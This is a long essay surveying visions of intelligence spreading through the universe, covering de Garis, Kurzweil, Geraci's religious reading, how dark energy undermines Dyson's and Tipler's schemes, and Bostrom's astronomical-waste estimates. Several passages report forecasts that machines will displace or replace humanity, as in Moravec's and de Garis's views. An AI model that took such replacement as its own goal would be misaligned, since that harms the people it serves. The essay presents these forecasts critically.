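De Garis also thinks artilects are inevitable, because people are curious and because the industries and armies that build intelligent machines will become too powerful to stop. He says it would "run counter to human nature" not to build them. Yet he ends his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and usually about half say no. He predicts that opponents will start a war that kills billions. According to the biography *Hugo de Garis*, he argues for both sides in his book before deciding that he is a Cosmist.

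His strongest point is that neither China nor the United States could risk letting the other get ahead in building robot soldiers. This is the same kind of problem as the race at Hanson's frontier, but it involves two governments that can easily reach each other instead of countless colonies light years apart. An agreement between the two governments would be hard, though much easier than one among the colonies.

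### Kurzweil's waking universe

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a happier picture, in which people merge with their machines. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) expects the resulting intelligence to use nearly all the matter and energy in and around the solar system by some time in the twenty-second century. He expects it to then spread to the rest of the universe because, he argues, wanting "ever-greater horizons" is "the nature of intelligence and evolution".

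Kurzweil gives a rough timetable. If computing capacity grows a thousandfold every decade, it will grow by a factor of 10^90 in 300 years. He compares this with Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits, and concludes that intelligence could saturate the universe within three centuries.

This requires a way around the speed of light, and Kurzweil says it is a conjecture that one exists. Otherwise an expansion that began today would get no farther than 300 light years in that time. The volume within reach would grow with the cube of time, so the machines would have eight times as much space when the time doubled. At Kurzweil's growth rate, however, computing would increase a thousandfold every ten years. Better hardware could make up the difference only until it reached its physical limits.

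In *Appendix L*, Michael Bess similarly argues that every exponential process in the real world eventually stops, as a nuclear chain reaction does when it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. He compares Kurzweil to Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, who also believed that history was heading toward a particular goal, whereas Bess thinks our destiny looks "frighteningly open-ended".

In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil also says that one could call saturating matter with intelligence "an end in itself", and that all the "dumb" matter around us will then "wake up". This wording makes the forecast sound like an improvement, since being awake seems better than being dumb. But stars aren't asleep in the way people are, and Kurzweil would need to explain why a universe full of thought is better than one with less, whatever the thoughts are about.

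Kurzweil left room for choice, but only at a very late stage. In 1999 he wrote that the fate of the universe (whether it will collapse or expand forever) is "a decision yet to be made", one we will consider "when the time is right". In the 2002 talk, minds that have filled the universe can decide whether to go on expanding. But Kurzweil thought that people were bound to merge with their machines unless they destroyed themselves first.

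Drexler placed the decision much earlier. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* warned that self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence could displace people, and treated this as a danger to prevent. He hoped that democracies would develop the technology first and have defences ready before anyone could misuse it. That would make them the kind of early coordinated actor that could stop Hanson's race. Drexler accepted nearly all the technical forecasts and expected machines at least as powerful as Moravec did, but he did not regard human replacement as fate.

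### Geraci's reading: stories of salvation

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that much of the appeal of these ideas comes from early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) describes how the ancient writers felt alienated from this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected people to receive purified bodies to live in it. Geraci finds the same pattern in popular books about robots, whose writers are dissatisfied with bodies that learn slowly and die, and expect people to live in cyberspace as uploads. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) adds that these writers consider the change both inevitable and morally good, much as the ancient writers thought God had ordained it.

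Some of the texts strongly support Geraci's argument. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest", and de Garis says that Cosmists will feel they are building gods. Tipler fits the argument better than either, because he promises resurrection and identifies the end of the universe with God, but Geraci's main texts are by Moravec and Kurzweil.

Moravec fits the pattern of the ancient stories less neatly. He hoped that machines would recreate the dead, and Geraci quotes his complaint that the worst thing about death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". But uploads in his cyberspace have to earn a living, disappear if they fail, and stop being human if they succeed. The ancient stories end with God defeating evil, while in Moravec's contests the cleverest win. De Garis, who has said that he fears for his grandchildren, offers most people only a terrible war, and nobody is saved in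 Hanson's model.

A prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. Geraci says his concern holds whether or not the predictions are accurate. Competition between colonies would work the same way without the Book of Revelation. His reading is more helpful in explaining why the authors welcomed the outcome so easily, since their readers already knew a story in which the end of the world is good news.

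Geraci supports this with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas allow a machine to have a spirit or take part in sacred life without replacing anyone. The roboticist Minoru Asada says people there think of a robot as "a friend or partner". The evidence is mostly quotations and a few rituals, and Geraci warns that the best-known example, Masahiro Mori's remark that robots have the Buddha-nature, means less than it seems to.

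*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) presents Syed Mustafa Ali's objection that Geraci's account misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. Moravec's and Hanson's vocabulary gives Ali some support. Moravec wrote of homesteading, and Hanson called colonists who slip ahead of the rest "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma early to claim land that had been taken from Native Americans. People who describe space as a frontier usually imagine themselves as the settlers, but in Moravec's version the inhabitants of Earth lose their land.

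Some people still hope to become machines. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) uses Geraci's work to describe how the dream of escaping the body passed from Moravec and Kurzweil to more recent enthusiasts. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told the guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because they could upload themselves instead.

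## What the accelerating universe did to Dyson's and Tipler's schemes (1998 onwards)

Dyson's society needed a universe that keeps getting colder, and Tipler's Omega Point needed one that collapses. In early 1998 two teams of astronomers announced evidence against both. They had studied exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae, which all have nearly the same true brightness, so the fainter ones must be farther away. Distant supernovae were fainter than they would be in a universe whose expansion is slowing, so the expansion had to be speeding up. Vaas puts the start of the acceleration about five billion years ago.

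A few physicists had already suspected that the universe contained more than matter. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that Joshua Frieman began planning a workshop on this "missing energy" in 1997 and at first attracted only a few dozen people. After the announcement, Frieman recalled, "everyone wanted to come". *Forecast for the Next Eon* retells the discovery through an imaginary civilisation whose astronomers think they live among infinitely many galaxies with no event horizon. They then learn that a cosmological constant makes up 90 percent of their universe's energy, which changes nothing near their home but makes their long-term prospects much worse.

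### A horizon and a minimum temperature

Lahav and Shah (2026) calculate in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that if dark energy is a true cosmological constant, the expansion rate will eventually settle at about 59 kilometres per second per megaparsec. At that rate, the distance between two galaxies that gravity does not hold together doubles every 11 or 12 billion years.

Krauss and Starkman put the resulting event horizon at about 18 billion light years. Since the visible universe has a radius of about 46 billion light years, signals and probes leaving now could reach at most about 6 percent of its volume.

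The galaxies within reach today will also move out of reach, except for those that gravity binds to ours. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in 150 billion years the expansion will stretch light from beyond our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of 5,000, and by the same factor again in every further 150 billion years. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from beyond the supercluster will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide, so astronomers will be unable to gather new evidence about the galaxies there.

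The horizon also sets a minimum temperature. It gives off faint radiation for the same reason that Hawking expected black holes to, at a temperature of

T = ħH/2πk

where H is the final expansion rate. This comes to about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the Big Bang will cool to that level in a little over a trillion years, after which space will get no colder.

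Dyson's scheme relied on each thought using less energy than the one before. At a constant temperature every thought uses the same amount, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts, however long the society sleeps between them. Refrigeration doesn't help, because keeping something colder than its surroundings takes more energy than it saves.

If the society's temperature falls as t^(−3/8), as Dyson proposed, it will take nearly 10^96 years to reach the minimum. By then the society will have had about 3 × 10^39 moments of consciousness, as many as in 10^30 human lifetimes. Its remaining energy would be enough for about twice that many more.

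### Krauss and Starkman's wider argument

Krauss and Starkman argued in a 1999 preprint, published in 2000, that life cannot last forever in any expanding universe, with or without a cosmological constant.

They first argued that no civilisation can ever collect more than a finite amount of energy. Matter thins out as space expands, so a machine that mines it has to keep extending its reach. Only gravity could pull in matter from far enough away, because electrical forces cancel out over long distances. But every mass has a limit beyond which the expansion, or the pull of some larger mass, overcomes its gravity. The one exception is a flat universe that contains only matter, where structures keep growing without limit, but the largest would eventually collapse into black holes, along with any civilisation inside them.

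Collecting radiation is no more promising. In the most favourable case Krauss and Starkman could devise, a collector would have to start with roughly ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe to gather unlimited energy. They also considered mining cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe, by creating pairs of black holes along them. But such pairs would also form naturally and eventually consume the strings.

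Dyson had already assumed that energy would be finite, so this argument alone does not undermine his scheme. But it leaves his society entirely dependent on hibernation, which Krauss and Starkman thought would also fail.

One difficulty is getting rid of heat. Dyson's formula for how much heat a radiator can give off fails once the heat's typical wavelength is longer than the radiator. An Earth-sized radiator would reach this limit at about 2 × 10^−10 kelvin, a temperature Dyson's society would reach after some 10^42 years. To keep cooling, the society would have to keep spreading its radiator over a larger volume. A finite object also absorbs only a finite number of particles of background radiation over all of future time. After some point it will probably never absorb another, and will have lost thermal contact with the rest of the universe.

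Another difficulty is waking up. An alarm clock that obeys Dyson's scaling rule has its own minimum temperature and keeps using power while everyone sleeps. Krauss and Starkman argue that even a clock that used energy only when it rang would exhaust any finite store, because it would have to ring infinitely many times. Any clock made from a finite number of particles will also eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it.

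Krauss and Starkman then dropped Dyson's scaling rule and asked whether a different kind of mind could do better. Reversible computing would save energy only while the computer stayed in thermal contact with its surroundings, and a mind with finite memory would still have to erase data. They accepted that a mind might keep rearranging the same data without erasing any, and called this a possible "nirvana", but they did not think it should count as life, a judgement much like Tipler's refusal to accept endless repetition.

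Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is that a finite system has too few states to perform an infinite number of computations, unless it only reshuffles the same data. Each time a computer erases something, it gives off heat, which leaves it in a state of lower energy. Infinitely many erasures would therefore require an infinite series of states, each lower in energy than the last. A finite amount of energy could cover such a series if the steps kept shrinking, but no finite system has infinitely many states just above its lowest one.

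Even so, there is enough energy for beings with a metabolism like ours to live for more than 10^50 years, long after the stars have died and possibly after matter itself has decayed.

### The replies

The argument about states holds only if the system stays the same size. In quantum mechanics, the gaps between a particle's energy levels shrink when it has more room, and doubling the width of its box cuts them to a quarter. A cloud of dust that spread out as the universe expanded would keep gaining lower states. This helps explain why Dyson gave up on immortality for digital minds but still had hopes for analog ones. If life runs on continuous processes, Vaas writes, finite energy might be enough and the alarm clocks would not necessarily break.

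Dyson's society could not survive forever under a true cosmological constant, even if it were analog. Its cloud could never act as a single system larger than the horizon, so the gaps between its energy levels would stop shrinking. Also, a mind with finite energy can dispose of only a finite amount of entropy once the temperature stops falling. If each thought produces at least some fixed amount of entropy, that mind can have only a finite number of thoughts, whether it is digital or analog.

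In 2002 Freese and Kinney worked out what happens if dark energy changes. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1, and anything with w below −1/3 can make the expansion accelerate. If w stays fixed at a value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion rate and the temperature of the horizon both fall as 1/t. Dyson's society has to cool faster than t^(−1/3) but no faster than t^(−1/2), so the horizon would always stay colder than the society.

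They also studied quintessence, a form of dark energy that comes from a field slowly rolling towards lower energy. In their example the field's energy varies as φ^n, where φ is the field's strength and n is negative. The horizon's temperature then falls as t^(−|n|/(4+|n|)). This is fast enough when n = −4, which gives t^(−1/2), but too slow when n = −1, which gives t^(−1/5). In general n must be below −2, so even dark energy that fades may fade too slowly.

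Freese and Kinney answered the argument about states in a similar way. In an accelerating universe, the size of the horizon determines the lowest energy a system can have. If the horizon grows, lower-energy states keep becoming available and the system never reaches a lowest one. They admitted that this was speculative, and that a system which keeps gaining states may not be finite. If it isn't, Krauss and Starkman's conclusion about finite systems could be correct but would not apply to it.

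They conceded that memory must remain finite while the expansion accelerates, because the material for building more will have passed out of reach. A society could then have infinitely many thoughts but remember only a limited number. Life might be immortal, they wrote, but "any individual is doomed to mortality". Quantum computers might let a society live exponentially longer on the same energy without changing whether its life was finite.

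Barrow, Tipler's former co-author, made a different suggestion with the physicist Sigbjørn Hervik. According to Vaas's summary, even very slight differences in how fast the universe expands in different directions would create temperature differences that could power a computer for any length of time. Tipler had hoped to draw energy from an uneven collapse in a similar way. The idea would not work with a true cosmological constant, which smooths out the differences in expansion exponentially fast.

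### Whether to wait for the cold

A minimum temperature of 2 × 10^−30 degrees rules out infinite thought, but it is still about 10^30 times colder than space is today. By Landauer's principle, a joule used at that temperature could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could now. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might therefore gather resources now and sleep until the universe has cooled. They called this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals, and offered it as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, since the Galaxy might contain old civilisations that are quiet because they are waiting.

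Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel published a rebuttal in 2019. The proposal assumes that a computer can get rid of unwanted information only by heating the cosmic background. But the universe today is full of matter far from its maximum entropy, and this matter can absorb the entropy instead. A blank memory is the simplest example. A computer can swap a billion unwanted bits for a billion blank ones, and in principle this takes no energy at any temperature.

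Any ordered matter can serve the same purpose, absorbing one bit for each bit erased. This rate doesn't improve as the universe cools, so a civilisation gains nothing by leaving the matter unused. Bennett and colleagues accepted that in the distant future the background may be the only place left to put entropy. But their argument removes the reason to sleep until then, and therefore removes this explanation of the silence.

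### What acceleration did to the Omega Point

If the universe accelerates forever, it never collapses and there is no Omega Point. Tipler had fewer alternatives than Dyson because, as *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* notes, he thought only a special class of closed universes allowed endless information processing. Deutsch had accepted the Omega Point only until evidence refuted it, and the acceleration looked like such evidence.

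Tipler admitted in 2007 that if the acceleration never stopped, intelligent life would die out and his theory would be false. But he believed that the laws of physics require life to survive, so he concluded that the acceleration must stop, and suggested how life would stop it.

His explanation again involves the Higgs field, whose lowest possible energy, he argued, corresponds to a negative cosmological constant that would cancel an underlying positive one. The field has not quite reached its lowest energy because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, so the cancellation is incomplete and the remainder drives the acceleration. Life could correct this by turning matter into energy through electroweak tunnelling, a process in which the particles that make up atoms disappear in a burst of other particles. If life converted enough matter quickly enough, the field would reach its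 lowest energy, the acceleration would end and the universe could collapse.

The Standard Model of particle physics allows electroweak tunnelling but predicts that it almost never happens at ordinary temperatures, and nobody has observed it. The proposed link between matter and acceleration is even more doubtful. Since the universe was two thirds of its present size, the density of matter has fallen more than threefold, while the density of dark energy has changed far less. If the excess of matter were responsible for dark energy, the two densities should have fallen together.

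The horizon is also a problem for Tipler's remedy. Life would have to convert matter throughout the universe, but probes from Earth can never reach most of it. Other civilisations would have to do this in every region beyond our reach, although Tipler's argument from the absence of aliens implies that civilisations are extremely rare.

### Is dark energy weakening?

For a quarter of a century the observations fitted a cosmological constant, which was the worst result for both schemes. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which uses a telescope in Arizona to measure the distances to galaxies, published evidence that dark energy is weakening. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Astronomers can use that distance as a ruler to work out how much the universe had expanded by different times.

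Cosmologists usually test for change with the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how w has changed. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. DESI's measurements of 14 million galaxies, combined with supernovae and the background radiation, gave about −0.75 and −0.86. On these figures the density of dark energy peaked more than four billion years ago and has been falling since. The discrepancy with a constant was 4.2 sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 37,000 tries.

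The evidence has since weakened. Lahav and Shah report that better calibration of the supernovae reduced the discrepancy to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma, or roughly one chance in 700 to 1,500. Physicists normally claim a discovery only at 5 sigma, about one in 1.7 million. By another statistical method, 3.2 sigma gives odds of only five to one in favour of dark energy that changes over time.

Supernova studies in 2026 gave mixed evidence for changing dark energy. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined two of the main collections into one set of 2,884 supernovae. Together with other data, this set favoured changing dark energy at 3.3 sigma by one measure and 3.1 by another, but a Bayesian comparison, which takes account of how many different results each model could have fitted, gave only a weak preference. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of data from the South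 Pole Telescope, found that two of the three supernova collections now give less than 3 sigma for changing dark energy.

A team at Yonsei University in Seoul had made a more radical claim in 2025. It argued that a supernova's brightness depends on the age of the star that exploded, and that after correcting for this the expansion is no longer accelerating. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reported that the expansion is still accelerating despite this claim. Lahav and Shah also say that detailed analysis does not support such a large age effect.

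The Dark Energy Survey, which photographed the southern sky from a telescope in Chile, is another check. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) found a discrepancy of 2.2 sigma in the survey's own data, and of 3.0 sigma after adding DESI and the background radiation. The discrepancy was still 2.6 sigma without the supernovae, so supernova calibration cannot be the whole explanation. On 16 November 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that the survey's final results "don't quite fit the leading theory of cosmology".

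Neutrinos provide a separate argument that dark energy changes over time. If dark energy is constant, the cosmological data imply that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to less than 0.048 electronvolts. Laboratory experiments show that the total must be at least 0.058. Letting dark energy vary raises the cosmological limit to 0.129 and removes the conflict.

However, fits that assume w has never changed give about −0.97, very close to the −1 of a cosmological constant. The fits with a changing w also require it to have been below −1 in the past, which the simplest quintessence models do not allow. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe is expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah prefer the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". They expect the Rubin Observatory in Chile to help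 settle the question, because with follow-up observations it should provide a hundred times as many supernovae as astronomers have observed so far.

### What each outcome would mean

| Future of dark energy | Dyson's endless thought | Tipler's Omega Point |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Fails because the temperature stops falling | Fails because there is no collapse |
| Fades while the expansion continues | Possible again if the other objections have answers | Fails because there is no collapse |
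| Gives way to a collapse | Fails because the universe heats up | Gets a collapse, but needs much more |
| Grows without limit | Fails because the expansion tears atoms apart | Fails for the same reason |

The last row describes a "Big Rip", which would require w to stay below −1. In DESI's figures, w is above −1 today, so they give no reason to expect a Big Rip.

Dyson's scheme would fare best if dark energy faded. Lahav and Shah extend DESI's formula into the future and find that in about six billion years matter would again dominate the expansion, which would then slow down forever. The event horizon would disappear, and the background temperature would fall as t^(−2/3), faster than Dyson's society needs to cool. Freese and Kinney's limit on memory, which holds only while the expansion accelerates, would no longer apply. Krauss and Starkman's objections about alarm clocks and black holes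 would remain.

This forecast relies heavily on a formula that cosmologists chose to describe the past. When the universe is four times its present size, the formula puts w at about 1.8. In most theories w cannot exceed 1, because pressure waves would then travel faster than light. The data suggest that dark energy may be fading now, but they provide little evidence about whether it will vanish.

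A collapse requires a further assumption. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, explain DESI's result by combining a negative cosmological constant with an axion, a hypothetical, extremely light particle. The axion field's energy outweighs the negative constant for now, so the expansion accelerates, but the constant will dominate as the field loses energy. With their best-fitting numbers, the universe reaches 1.69 times its present size in about 11 billion years and ends in a Big Crunch in about 20 billion.

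The timing is very uncertain. Using average values instead of the best-fitting ones puts the crunch about seven billion years later. The data are also consistent with a constant of zero, which would mean no collapse. Luu and colleagues relied on the original 4.2 sigma result, which has since weakened. Lahav and Shah conclude that the data do not favour any model in which the universe collapses.

Even if the collapse came, Dyson's calculation for a closed universe would still rule out endless thought on finite energy, and Tipler's civilisation would have very little time to prepare. Tipler allowed about 10^18 years before the contraction began, nearly a hundred million times as long as in this model. Light leaving Earth today would not reach galaxies now 20 billion light years away, less than halfway to the edge of the visible universe, before the crunch. Life from Earth therefore could not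 spread everywhere in time to steer the collapse.

Tipler's scheme also requires a finite universe, so that light can travel all the way round it. A negative cosmological constant can make even an infinite universe collapse, but life spreading from a limited number of planets could never fill it. Astronomers have found no clear sign that space curves back on itself, though it might do so on a scale too large to detect.

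The collapse would also have to be uneven, flattening the universe in one direction after another. Vaas doubts that anyone could manipulate dark energy to help with this if dark energy is a uniform property of space. Luu and colleagues' model poses a further problem because the energy of the axion field's motion comes to dominate the collapse. Tipler's scheme needs infinitely many changes of direction, but the physicists Vladimir Belinskii and Isaak Khalatnikov showed in 1973 that a field of this kind stops them after a finite number.

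Finally, Luu and colleagues expect the shrinking universe to squeeze matter together, probably into giant black holes. Each would have an event horizon, and the Omega Point requires a universe with no event horizons.

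## How cosmic estimates became arguments about moral value (2002 to 2014)

Dyson's society would have lost nothing by starting late, because it could expect infinitely many thoughts whenever it began. The accelerating expansion of the universe seemed to make the total finite, which meant that some of it could be wasted. Two papers in 2002 estimated how much humanity was wasting by staying on Earth. They used the same kinds of estimate as the visions of the 1990s, but treated a universe full of minds as something people could fail to bring about.

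### Counting the cost of delay

One of the two came from an astronomer in Belgrade. Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, proposed comparing civilisations by their total number of observer-moments, which are short stretches of conscious experience. He preferred these to a count of people because future people might live far longer than we do, or think faster. The total is

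Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt

where N is the number of observers at time t, σ is the average rate at which each has observer-moments, and the integral covers the civilisation's whole history. In the expanded version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he conjectures that intelligent communities tend to maximise Θ, other things being equal.

Ćirković admits that this prediction about how civilisations behave is highly uncertain, but he also draws advice from it. While his imaginary civilisation expects to last forever, it is in no hurry, and its members can devote themselves to art and a better life. Once they discover the cosmological constant, they have a reason to settle other stars as early as possible, provided they want to maximise Θ. He warns that people on Earth might lose a "substantial fraction" of their possible observer-moments by being too cautious about space, and perhaps already have.

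Ćirković's estimate of the loss starts with the Local Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Its stars give off at least 10^12 times as much light as the Sun, and nearly all of it disperses unused. By Landauer's principle, a century of that energy could erase about 5 × 10^70 bits at the temperature of the background radiation. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of that energy. He then divided by 10^23 bits, Dyson's figure for a human being, and concluded that 5 × 10^46 potential human lifetimes are lost with each century of delay.

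However, Dyson's figure covers one moment of consciousness, about a second, not a lifetime. The calculation therefore gives 5 × 10^46 moments. A hundred-year life contains about three billion of these, so the loss is about 1.6 × 10^37 lives per century, which is still far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

The "substantial fraction" is harder to defend. Even if the stars shone for only another ten billion years, a century would be a hundred-millionth of that time. Delay means losing an enormous number of lives but only a tiny share of the total, and the other 2002 paper based its argument on this difference.

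### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Nick Bostrom presented "Astronomical Waste" in the same online symposium as Ćirković's paper, and the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published it in 2003. Bostrom thought Ćirković's estimate was too high for a lower bound, because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing. He based his own estimate on machines that engineers had at least described on paper.

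He took the Virgo Supercluster, another name for the Local Supercluster, to contain 10^13 stars. For the computing power that a civilisation could get from each star, he used Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations a second. He allowed 10^17 operations a second for a human brain, and assumed that simulating its surroundings would not take much more. The number of minds that could run at once is then

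10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each person lives for a hundred years, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to about 10^29.

For readers who doubted that a person could exist in a computer, he added a biological estimate. He supposed that 10^10 people, slightly more than live on Earth now, could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent about 10^14 lives, again rounded up. This estimate is lower than the computer-based one by a factor of 10^15, and it doesn't depend on substrate independence.

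The digital estimate depends heavily on the computing power assumed for a human brain. With Moravec's 10^14 operations a second instead of 10^17, the loss would be 10^41 lives per century. Bostrom chose a number near the top of the usual range, which lowers his total. He considered Ćirković's estimate too generous, but his own is about six times higher once Ćirković's is corrected to count lifetimes properly. This is partly because Dyson's measure includes the heat of a whole human body.

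### From speed to safety

By these numbers, if better technology led people to settle the supercluster one second earlier, it would add about 10^29 lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save. Bostrom still thought preventing existential risks mattered more than speed, because people might never settle the supercluster at all. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it can become.

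The comparison takes only a little algebra. Suppose a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting there. A delay of d years loses d years of that value, with probability p. Raising the probability by Δp gains Δp of the full T years. The two are equally important when

d = T × Δp/p

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, p is close to 1 and Δp is one percentage point, then d is ten million years. Bostrom therefore wrote that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same formula, a reduction of one in a hundred million would be worth a delay of ten years. Since people today could probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades, he concluded that almost any effect on safety matters more than an effect on speed.

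The formula includes neither the number of stars nor the computing power of each. The choice between speed and safety therefore depends only on the length of the future, and is the same with 10^23 biological people as with 10^38 digital ones. The population figures do matter in a different comparison, between protecting the distant future and helping people alive now.

Ćirković had also mentioned existential risks, but saw them as another reason to hurry, since a civilisation confined to one planet is easier to destroy. Bostrom's trade works only if waiting is fairly safe. If humanity faced a steady one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a ten-million-year wait. This matters much less for a delay of a few decades, so the ten million years are best read as a way to compare the value of speed and safety rather than as a proposal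 to wait that long.

### What the argument assumes about ethics

Bostrom addressed the paper mainly to utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce. He told them that reducing existential risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument depends on future lives being worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide decent conditions. He also said that the value could come from things other than pleasure, such as friendship, good character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as one person's good life doesn't count for less because many others are living good lives too.

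Lives in the distant future must also count for nearly as much as lives today. Bostrom said some discounting for time would leave his conclusion intact, but the rate would have to be very small. Suppose the value of a life falls by 0.001% for each year it lies in the future. A life ten million years from now would then count for less than one today by a factor of more than 10^43, enough to cancel the estimate of 10^38.

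A more disputed premise is that creating happy people is good, as well as making existing people happier. On a "person-affecting" view, we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so it is no loss to anyone if other people never come into being, however many there could have been. Extinction would still be terrible for the roughly six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, but it would not outweigh every other concern.

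Bostrom thought that even people with this view might care about the stars' resources. If medicine or uploading let some people now alive survive for millions of years, they could enjoy those resources themselves. They would need the technology to be safe, but also to arrive before they died, so for them speed would regain much of the importance it loses in the main argument.

Finally, the argument assumes that we should multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, even when the value is enormous and the change in probability is tiny. It therefore gives very small reductions in risk great weight against guaranteed present benefits.

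### Launching probes to other galaxies

Bostrom had limited himself to one supercluster because it was big enough to make his point. In 2013 two of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimated how far a civilisation could go using only the resources of our solar system. *Eternity in six hours* begins with dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to mine the planet and send material into orbit. Other machines would turn that material into mirrors that sent back more power.

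*Eternity in six hours* describes dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors. It assumes that a third of the captured sunlight reaches the mine as usable power, that a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Because new collectors provide more power for mining, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Half of the planet would provide almost four kilograms of material for every square metre of the swarm, much more than a thin reflective film needs.

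Each probe carries a machine weighing only 30 grams that can build everything else on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated this weight by comparing the machine with living things, such as a one-gram acorn that can build an oak. Magnetic guns or lasers near the Sun launch the probes, which need rockets only to slow down at their destination.

| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of one probe | Present distance of the farthest galaxies reached | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the launch energy |
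|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title are the longest of these times. They begin only after the swarm is complete, and the journeys to the farthest galaxies would take billions of years. The energy figures allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99 percent of light speed. At that speed, a dust grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe.

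The time needed to power the launches depends heavily on the payload's mass. A 30-gram payload would require an afternoon's sunlight, but with Freitas's 500-tonne design, the swarm would need between about 900 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg rightly regard this as brief on a cosmic scale.

They name the dust and the rockets' efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, a probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of roughly 31, which they round up to 35. If space contained ten times as much dangerous dust, the number of probes needed to get one to the farthest galaxies at 99 percent of light speed would rise from about 31 to 7 × 10^14. Better shielding or a way to brake against a galaxy's magnetic field might solve these problems, but the paper assumes neither.

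Waiting also puts some galaxies out of reach. Krauss and Starkman's figure for the event horizon implies that the distance a signal sent from Earth can ever reach, measured using galaxies' present positions, shrinks by about one light year every year. A ten-million-year delay would therefore lose less than 0.2 percent of the reachable volume, which hardly changes Bostrom's comparison between speed and safety.

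The paper's main subject is the Fermi paradox. If crossing between galaxies is this easy, we have to explain the absence of visitors from millions of galaxies as well as from our own. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that expansion does not require an entire civilisation to want it, because a small group with enough energy could begin alone. Other groups might flee from their government, which might then send "police probes" ahead of them. The paper also lists utilitarians who hope to spread value through the universe among the groups that might want to settle it, so the moral argument for expansion had become one of the reasons to predict it.

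*Eternity in six hours* ends by citing "Astronomical Waste" and suggesting that, if we are alone, we may have a duty to protect the value our descendants could bring to an "otherwise empty and value-less universe". The physics can support the claim that the universe is empty, but calling it valueless is a moral judgement, which someone who thinks stars and galaxies have value of their own would reject.

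### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these calculations together under the name "cosmic endowment", the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. He estimates that probes could reach 6 × 10^18 stars at 50 percent of the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99 percent. These figures equal the galaxy counts in *Eternity in six hours* multiplied by about fifty billion stars per galaxy.

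The book again gives a biological estimate. If a tenth of the stars have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, the reachable universe could produce about 10^35 hundred-year lives. If people also lived in O'Neill cylinders, which are huge rotating space habitats, the total might be 10^43.

The digital estimate is much larger. It assumes that a human mind can run as an emulation, a working computer model of a brain.

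| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stars within reach at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10^20 |
| Operations per second powered by one star | 10^47 |
| Operations per second from all the stars | 10^67 |
| Seconds for which a typical star shines | 10^18 |
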